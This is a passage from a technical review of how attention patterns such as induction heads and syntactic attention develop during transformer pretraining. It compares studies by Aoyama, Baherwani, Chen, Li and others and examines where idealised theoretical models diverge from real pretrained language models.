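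More attention heads helped on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for patterns independently, so a model with more heads is more likely to find the right one. On the parity task, a model with 128 one-dimensional heads learned quickly, while adding layers slowed or stopped learning, so "larger" has to mean wider here. The second task needed heads with more dimensions, probably because they also have to carry information about which rule applies.

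The researchers also trained 160-million-weight models on artificial sequences, either nested brackets or the output of neural cellular automata (small networks that update a grid of cells), and then on 10 billion tokens of web text. On average, these models learned to complete repeated words after fewer training tokens than models that started on web text, even counting the artificial tokens. They did not consistently learn to continue numbered lists earlier. The experiment used four seeds and the timing varied widely, so the result is suggestive at best.

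### Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, changed which attention patterns a model could learn, whereas patching tests what a trained network can do with a different pattern. They studied syntactic attention, the attention between grammatically linked words that BERT develops abruptly in ordinary training. It appears as the loss begins a steep drop, between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Later in the same drop, the model's score improves on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

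To test whether the attention causes the improvement, they added a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in D(i)}\gamma(i,j).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}}$ is the usual masked-prediction loss, $D(i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the strongest attention between the two words in any head. A positive $\lambda$ penalises syntactic attention, and a negative one rewards it. An automatic parser supplied the grammatical links. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. The researchers trained each model further on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

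| Syntactic attention | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Chen and colleagues' conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability is too strong. The model penalised for syntactic attention throughout training kept about 70 per cent of the normal model's advantage over chance on BLiMP, where chance is 0.5. The researchers note that a model can eventually find other ways to represent some of what it loses. Rewarding syntactic attention left the BLiMP score unchanged and made all the other measures worse. Some syntactic attention seems to help with grammar, but increasing it beyond what a model develops naturally does not.

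The effect of the penalty depended heavily on when it ended. Models trained with the penalty showed their own early improvement at about step 6,000, which Chen and colleagues attribute to an alternative strategy that competes with syntactic attention.

- When the penalty ended well before step 6,000, syntactic attention later appeared sooner and in a larger jump than in normal training.
- When it ended during this early improvement, the model was worse on every measure than with any other timing.
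- When it ended afterwards, the jump in syntactic attention never came, though the damage to the other measures was limited.

This suggests a model that settles on one strategy early may not switch to another later. However, a brief penalty has only a small benefit. A loss of 1.75 instead of 1.77 means the model gives the correct word about 2 per cent more probability, and this advantage stopped being significant with longer training.

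It is also unclear what the early penalty suppresses. In normal training, syntactic attention appears around step 20,000, so there is little of it to suppress in the first 3,000 steps. Grammatically linked words are often next to each other, so the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes the early model treat a text more like an unordered collection of words. If so, the experiment shows that early local attention affects later learning, a broader claim than one about syntax.

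*Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) raises similar doubts about grammar in tests on trained models. It compares interventions on heads that link verbs to their subjects with the same interventions on other heads. Intervening on the syntax heads had a significantly stronger effect on grammatical predictions in only one of the two measures. Information about the subject apparently also reaches the output by other routes.

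Training settings also affect when syntactic attention develops. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025), Aoyama and Wilcox treat induction heads and syntactic attention as signs of a single early transition, and found that batch size shifts the timing of both in a similar way. Catteau and colleagues found syntactic attention heads in BERT only when it was trained on enough text. Nobody has yet fitted a formula like the one for induction heads to syntactic attention.

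### Does model size matter?

Aoyama and colleagues found that when induction heads emerge does not depend on model size. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models acquire skills earlier, and that these skills depend on attention patterns that include the kind of copying induction heads do. These results seem to conflict, but the two groups measured different things.

| | Aoyama and colleagues | Baherwani and colleagues |
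|---|---|---|
| Measure | Highest prefix-matching score of any head | Whether the model's top prediction is correct |
| Test text | Random tokens, repeated | One prompt per task |
| Date | When the score starts to rise | First checkpoint with the correct answer |
| Model sizes | 50 million to 6.9 billion weights | 14 to 410 million weights |
| Variation between seeds | At most about 16 per cent in updates | Large, and some small models never succeed |
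| Effect of size | None detected | Larger models earlier on average |

The evidence that model size has no effect is weaker than it looks. The estimated effect is almost exactly zero ($p = 0.97$), but over the 140-fold range of sizes in the data, the 95 per cent confidence interval is consistent with the largest models needing anywhere from about half to nearly twice as many updates as the smallest. All the models above 350 million weights are Pythia models, whose checkpoints near the predicted step are at steps 256, 512 and 1,000, so a difference of less than a factor of two would be hard to detect.

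Aoyama and colleagues also timed recall accuracy, which measures the whole model, and its timing didn't depend on model size either. So their conflict with Baherwani and colleagues can't be explained by saying that one study measured a head and the other a skill.

The choice of prompt and the threshold for success may matter more. In random sequences, nothing the model has learned about language favours a particular wrong token, but in a real prompt the right answer has to beat tokens that are likely for other reasons. The sentence about Mary and John shows how much the criterion matters. Dahiya and Blondin compared only the two names and found that the fully trained 160-million-weight Pythia model is almost always right. Baherwani and colleagues required the correct name to be the top prediction overall, and report that most seeds often lack this ability even at the size of GPT-2 small,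 which has 124 million weights.

These results could be reconciled if induction heads begin to form at about the same time in models of all sizes, but smaller models take longer to turn them into correct answers on particular prompts. This is an inference that neither group has tested. The later steps could include strengthening the heads, adding others and overcoming competing predictions. Completing a repeated word, the task closest to a plain induction test, fits this account because even the smaller models learn it early. Copying a string fits less well, because some small models never learn it even though it also seems suited to induction heads.

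Larger models do not form induction heads sooner. This also counts against the idea that larger models learn other skills sooner because they have more heads, each searching independently for the right pattern. Induction heads may not depend on such a search, because the copying step gives the matching step a useful gradient long before the circuit works. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial tasks involve fixed positions, and that patterns that depend on the text's content may behave differently.

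Researchers could test this account by applying both measures to the same runs. The existing PolyPythias checkpoints would let them compare each run's prefix-matching scores with when it learns each skill. New runs with more frequent checkpoints around step 400 would show whether the heads start to form at the same time.

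## Where the idealised models fail for real pre-trained models

The proofs about topics describe a one-layer network that fills in masked words in documents without word order. The experiments on copying heads mostly use sequences whose rules change from one sequence to the next. Language models train on neither kind of data, so each result needs to be checked on a real model. Li and colleagues ran the most direct checks of the topic results.

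### Words that belong to several topics

Their proofs need topics that share no words. Natural topics do share words: "court", for example, belongs to both law and tennis.

Li and colleagues measured same-topic ratios in five pretrained models, using the 100 topics they had fitted to Wikipedia. They first assigned each word to a single topic, as the theory requires, then counted it in every topic where it ranked among the most probable words. Four of the models, BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, are closely related and read text in both directions. The fifth, BART, reads corrupted text in both directions and writes out the original from left to right. The ranges in the table cover three cutoffs for the number of words per topic.

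| Model | Cosine ratio, one topic per word | Cosine ratio, several topics | Attention ratio, one topic per word | Attention ratio, several topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.11–1.21 | 0.97–1.14 | 1.22–1.32 | 1.13–1.23 |
| ALBERT | 3.24–5.64 | 1.54–4.15 | 1.22–1.33 | 1.11–1.23 |
| BART | 1.63–2.80 | 1.06–2.51 | 1.23–1.35 | 1.11–1.27 |
| ELECTRA | 5.98–7.70 | 5.28–6.39 | 1.95–2.14 | 1.48–1.70 |
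| RoBERTa | 5.24–6.44 | 4.39–5.20 | 1.22–1.40 | 1.12–1.19 |

With one topic per word, every ratio is above 1. With several topics per word, four of the 45 ratios fall below 1. Three are BERT's, and the fourth and lowest, 0.85, is an inner-product ratio for BART. An untrained BERT gives ratios between 0.998 and 1.002 in both cases. The prediction for attention therefore still holds in all five models when topics overlap, although the effect is smaller, and the prediction for embeddings clearly holds in three.

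The choice of test words also favours the theory. Each topic keeps at most 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary, so 100 topics cover at most a fifth of it, or a twentieth under the strictest cutoff. These are the words most typical of some topic, such as "calculus". The theory is meant to cover every word, but nobody has tested it on the rest. Li and colleagues expect that similar theorems could be proved for overlapping topics, but they have not proved them.

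### Topics or simple co-occurrence

Words share a topic because they tend to occur in the same documents, so the ratios might only reflect how often words occur together. To check this, Li and colleagues compared BERT's same-topic pairs with an equal number of the word pairs that occur together most often in a sample of Wikipedia.

| Number of pairs | Cosine, same topic | Cosine, most frequent pairs | Attention, same topic | Attention, most frequent pairs |
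|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 0.468 | 0.316 | 0.0066 | 0.0075 |
| 435 | 0.461 | 0.311 | 0.0062 | 0.0070 |
| 1,711 | 0.425 | 0.323 | 0.0060 | 0.0068 |

Same-topic words have more similar embeddings than the most frequent pairs, but they attend to each other less. Li and colleagues conjecture that simple co-occurrence counts cannot fully explain how BERT treats topics.

This is probably right about raw counts, but they are a weak measure of how related two words are, because common words often co-occur even if they are unrelated. Dividing BERT's same-topic cosines by its cosine ratios gives averages of 0.38 to 0.41 for words from different topics. The pairs that co-occur most often therefore have less similar embeddings than ordinary pairs from different topics, which suggests that the comparison mainly picks out common words with unusual embeddings. A fairer test would rank pairs by how much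 more often than chance they co-occur, as Karkada and colleagues' theory of word2vec does. LDA uses only word counts per document, so its topics cannot contain any information that those counts lack.

BERT's attention may favour frequent word pairs because of fixed phrases, whose words stand next to each other. If this guess is right, the preference depends on word order, which text generated from a topic model leaves out.

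### Predicting the next word instead of masked ones

Apart from BART's decoder, the theory and all the measurements so far concern models that attend to context on both sides of a word. Most current language models predict the next token, and nobody seems to have measured same-topic ratios in such a model. The closest test is *Deep de Finetti* (Zhang, McCoy and colleagues, 2023), which examined whether next-token models encode the topic mixture of a whole document.

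Their argument starts from exchangeable sequences, whose probability stays the same when the words change places. LDA documents have this property. According to de Finetti's theorem, such a sequence behaves as if someone had first drawn a hidden cause $\theta$ and then drawn each word independently given $\theta$. The best prediction of the next word is then

$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n}) = \int p(x_{n+1}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid x_{1:n})\,d\theta.$$

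For topic text, $\theta$ is the document's topic mixture, so a model must estimate this mixture to predict well. A masked model can use one estimate for all the hidden words in a document, because they share the same visible words, whereas a next-token model has to revise its estimate after every word. Suppose each document is entirely about animals or entirely about music, with equal probability, and "frog" is four times as likely in an animal document as in a music document. After "frog", the probability that the document is about animals is 0.8. After a second word that is also four times as likely in an animal document, it is $16/17 \approx 0.94$.

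Natural language is not exchangeable, since reordering the words of a sentence usually ruins it. Zhang and colleagues reply that reordering hardly changes what a text is about, so the argument may hold approximately for topics even though it fails for grammar.

To test this, they fitted LDA to two collections, 20 Newsgroups (informal posts) and WikiText. They then trained a linear probe to predict each document's LDA topic mixture from a model's final-layer vectors. The table shows how often the probe's top topic matched LDA's.

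| Model | Newsgroups, 20 topics | Newsgroups, 100 topics | WikiText, 20 topics | WikiText, 100 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 61.4% | 42.3% | 86.7% | 73.9% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 62.6% | 43.3% | 87.3% | 70.4% |
| BERT, 110 million weights | 56.3% | 38.6% | 84.9% | 72.4% |
| GPT-2, untrained | 27.3% | 13.8% | 58.1% | 32.9% |

Next-token training therefore produces vectors from which a probe can predict a document's topics about as well as it can after masked training. However, a probe on the untrained network already scores 58 per cent. Random embeddings give each word its own vector, so the probe itself can learn which words go with which topic. Some of the trained models' accuracy presumably comes from this too.

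Zhang and colleagues used synthetic documents to test whether their probes' accuracy came from what the network had learned or from the probes themselves. They trained five next-token models, each on text from a different topic model, then probed each network on all five datasets. The probes did well only on documents from the topic model that had generated the network's training text, so the network had learned those topics. They did not run this control on natural text, where the true topics are unknown.

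These results do not show where the topic information is. The probe uses the final vectors, whereas the theory makes predictions about embeddings, value matrices and attention. Papadimitriou and Prince's results give reason to doubt that the information is in the embeddings, because Pythia's input embeddings reflect which words can replace each other more than which words share a subject. The models are also old (Llama 2 dates from 2023), and there seems to be no equivalent test on a current next-token model.

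### What a bag of words leaves out

On topic text, a network loses almost nothing by averaging over the whole document, so attention has little to learn. In natural text, attending to particular positions improves prediction. The topic theory cannot predict previous-token heads or induction heads, because both depend on word order, and in an LDA document the current word gives no information about the next one once the topics are known. In the experiment by Aoyama and colleagues that comes closest to this setting, each token was independent of the one before, and no head reached a high prefix-matching score. The theory also does not account for attention sinks, because it treats every position as informative.

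Distance creates a problem for the real-model test as well. Writers put related words close together, and trained heads often favour nearby words, so a same-topic ratio above 1 could partly measure distance. Suppose a model gives words within ten positions five times as much attention as other words, whatever their topic. If 30 per cent of same-topic pairs are that close but only 20 per cent of other pairs, the ratio is

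$$\frac{0.3\times5+0.7}{0.2\times5+0.8} = \frac{2.2}{1.8} \approx 1.22.$$

The percentages are invented, but the result equals the lowest one-topic attention ratio for BERT. Correcting for document length does not remove this effect, and the untrained control cannot reveal it because an untrained model does not favour nearby words. Comparing word pairs at equal distances would show how much of the ratio is due to topics.

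Repetition is also more informative in natural text than in a topic model. If an article mentions a person's surname once, it will probably do so again, whereas in an LDA document with known topics, an earlier occurrence doesn't change a word's probability. Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez instead assume that the correct next token has always occurred already. Aoyama and colleagues report that only 17 per cent of tokens in 64-token chunks of web text have occurred earlier in the chunk. Longer contexts raise that share, but the assumption is still false for the first use of a word. The result that attention preserves a topic's ranking of tokens may therefore apply, at most, to the copying part of a model's predictions.

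### Infinitely many topics

The second-stage attention theorem assumes that the number of topics grows without limit, but this assumption seems to matter less than the others. Li and colleagues calculated the loss numerically for 100 topics of 300 words each, which matches the size of BERT's vocabulary, in documents with 20, 40, 60 or 80 topics. The region of lowest loss resembled the one the theorem predicts, and the attention required in this region increased with the number of topics in the document, as in the theorem.

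The theorem's prediction is less certain for documents with few topics. Its lower limit on relative same-topic attention is about $0.58(\tau-1)$ for a document with $\tau$ topics, and most of the synthetic documents had two to four. With two topics the limit is 0.58, so the theorem does not guarantee that a word attends more to its own topic. The trained models showed that preference anyway.

### Whether the value matrix learns first

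The two-stage assumption affects every conclusion about what attention learns, because it fixes the value matrix that attention works with. Li and colleagues tested it by training a four-layer model with four heads per layer on Wikipedia. They started all the matrices near zero and trained them together. For roughly the first 100 steps, the value matrices of all four layers grew and changed direction quickly while the query and key matrices stayed small. From then until step 400, the query and key matrices grew.

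The pattern can therefore occur in a multi-layer model on real text, but the stages are still usually not visible at default settings, and the value matrix keeps rotating in the second one. Li and colleagues nevertheless maintain that the approximation captures every qualitative feature of normal training. That is hard to reconcile with these two caveats, unless the claim is only about the end of training. On synthetic documents, the final weights did match the analysis.

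A later proof supports the order itself. In Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, a network with one attention head has to decide whether a sequence of any length contains a particular symbol, which it must discover from labelled examples. If $\gamma_i$ is the total attention on symbol $i$ and $\beta_i$ is that symbol's output weight, the network computes

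$$f = \sum_i \beta_i\gamma_i - 1,$$

and the right answer is 1 if the symbol occurs and −1 if it does not. A weight of 2 for the target symbol and 0 for the others solves the task, as long as the head puts all its attention on the target when it is present.

Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that gradient descent finds this solution if it takes one step on the output weights, then one step on attention, and then finishes training the output weights. If the attention step comes first, starting from uniform attention, later training of the output weights cannot make up for it for every possible target. For example, when all the output weights are equal, $f$ is the same whatever the head attends to, because the attention shares sum to one, so the gradient for the first attention step is zero.

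When Han and Ghoshdastidar trained the output weights and attention together, the output weights also separated first. This is good evidence that learning the output first is useful, not just mathematically convenient. But their proof assumes this schedule, and their further experiments use formal languages, regression and in-context learning tasks rather than natural text. They describe the schedule as a potentially reasonable simplification of how Transformers train.

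### When attention hardly needs to learn

Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, treat the relative speed of the two parts as something to vary instead of assuming it. They use a one-layer next-token model and, following Tian and colleagues, texts that mix words specific to one continuation with common words. In a simplified version of this setting, two numbers describe all of training. One is the strength $\mu_{OV}$ of the output and value matrices, and the other is the strength $\mu_{QK}$ of the query and key matrices. With $m$ informative and $n$ uninformative positions, the share of attention on informative words is

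$$\alpha = \frac{m\,e^{\mu_{QK}}}{m\,e^{\mu_{QK}}+n}.$$

Until attention saturates, $\mu_{OV}$ grows like $\ln(1+t)$ and $\mu_{QK}$ like $r\,\ln^2(1+t)$, where $t$ is training time and $r$ is the query–key learning rate divided by the output–value learning rate. Attention depends on the output because $\mu_{OV}$ is a factor in the gradient for $\mu_{QK}$.

In the simulations, $m=5$ and $n=50$, so uniform attention gives $\alpha = 5/55 \approx 0.09$. The loss fell to zero for every value of $r$. When $r$ was 100, almost all the attention went to informative words, but when $r$ was 0.01, attention stayed close to uniform. In that case, the output matrices had solved the task by themselves, which left almost no error to train the attention.

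Attention weights may therefore change little in the second stage of two-stage training. A proof of which weights are optimal for a frozen value matrix does not show that a model will reach them, particularly when uniform attention is nearly as good, as it is on topic text.

Vashisht and Ramaswamy also trained models on three labelled language tasks, with and without a query–key learning rate 20 to 100 times higher. The last column of the table gives the share of examples in which a large part of the attention falls on words marked as relevant.

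| Task | Layers | Test score, equal rates → faster query–key learning | Concentrated attention, equal rates → faster query–key learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions (SQuAD) | 6 | 56.1 → 56.9 | 13% → 43% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1 | 92.4 → 93.4 | 42% → 77% |
| Detecting hate speech | 1 | 55.7 → 56.9 | 0% → 44% |

Models with nearly the same accuracy can have very different attention patterns, depending on a training setting that most theory fixes by assumption. However, this evidence comes from short training runs on labelled tasks, and nobody has repeated the experiment while pretraining a large model.

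Evidence is mixed on the order in which components develop during real pretraining. In Xu's measurements of Pythia 1B, the main induction head's outputs changed before its attention did, which fits value-first learning, but Dahiya and Blondin's name-suppressing head developed in the reverse order. In He and colleagues' study, Pythia's unembedding lagged behind the hidden states, which does not fit a theory in which the output matrix always develops first. The order probably differs between heads and may depend on whether a head is learning to copy or to correct other heads.

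### Merged matrices and missing layers

Theorists often replace a product of two matrices with a single matrix. Li and colleagues do this for the value and output matrices, and Im and colleagues do it for the query and key matrices. This changes the path gradient descent takes, even when the matrices are large enough that the network can still compute the same functions. Vashisht and Ramaswamy prove that training two factors from balanced starting weights resembles training their product with a learning rate that grows as the product grows.

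In their one-layer experiments with equal learning rates, models with a merged output–value matrix put most of their attention on informative words, while models with fully separate matrices often predicted correctly with little attention to them. To see why, they fixed the share of attention on informative words and trained only the output and value matrices. With separate matrices, the loss came close to zero at a share of 0.2, and raising the share beyond 0.4 helped little. With a merged matrix, more attention kept reducing the loss over a wider range. Theories that merge these two matrices may therefore overstate how sharply attention concentrates in a real head. This is an inference from one synthetic task, and other factors also affect attention in a deep network.

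The single-layer assumption is a stricter limit. No theorem about one layer can describe an ordinary induction circuit, in which a head in one layer prepares keys for a head in a later layer. The effect of leaving out MLPs and normalisation is harder to judge. Vashisht and Ramaswamy name both as possible sources of dynamics that their theory does not cover, although attention did become sharper in their six-layer model.

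Im and colleagues defend leaving out MLPs by citing recent work in which attention-only models match the performance of models with MLPs. Their test on Pythia gives this choice a little more support, since removing the MLPs' contribution noticeably changed the comparison only in the first layer. But a model without MLPs may learn differently even if it performs as well.

Im and colleagues defend studying the start of training by arguing that core abilities such as induction heads appear early and persist. The ability does persist, but the heads that provide it often change. Of the heads that Xu found to be induction heads at either the first stage or the end, only about a third were induction heads at both. Pythia's weights also drift away from the predictions based on word counts as training continues. Im and colleagues acknowledge that the early features change the model's text output only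 slightly, and they see these features as an anchor for what it learns later. That is plausible for an association such as "fish" with "pond", but removing the predicted part of the weights from a real model's checkpoint and continuing training would be a much better test.

### New rules for every sequence

The synthetic sequence tasks keep word order and often use two layers, so they avoid several problems of topic text. Their main idealisation is that the rules change from one sequence to the next, as in Edelman and colleagues' Markov chains. Aoyama and colleagues object to using such tasks as models of pretraining because batches of real text are unlikely to come from completely different distributions. A language model can store a lasting pair such as "Barack Obama" in its weights, which is impossible when every sequence has a new transition table.

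This makes it hard to tell from these tasks why a real model, which has both options, forms copying heads at all. Bietti and colleagues' mixture of fixed and changing pairs offers a partial explanation. Stephanie Chan and colleagues' 2022 experiments on classifying images from a few examples, summarised by Aoyama and colleagues, offer another. Data with clusters of similar items and changing class membership promoted learning from context but reduced learning in the weights. Only a Zipfian distribution of labels gave high levels of both. Word frequencies in natural language are also Zipfian, which may help explain how language models come to do both, although labelled images are very different from text.

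Some results from artificial sequences carry over to natural text better than others:

| Result on artificial sequences | Evidence from natural text |
|---|---|
| A previous-token head and a later induction head form a copying circuit | Both kinds of head occur in pretrained models |
| Learning to count single tokens delays learning from pairs | No direct test seems to exist |
| Copying heads need repetitions above a boundary of frequency and reliability | Heads form well below that boundary |
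| The full circuit takes time proportional to the square of the sequence's length | Longer contexts usually reduce the number of updates needed |

The last row shows the clearest failure. In Muşat and colleagues' analysis, doubling the number of pairs in a long list makes the circuit take four times as long to form. In Aoyama and colleagues' formula for natural text, doubling the context length reduces the number of updates needed by about 35 per cent. The artificial list contains one useful repetition however long it is, so extra pairs only make the right item harder to find. A longer piece of natural text usually contains more repeated phrases, and each update also averages over more predictions. The heads still need more training tokens in longer contexts, but only about 30 per cent more for each doubling.
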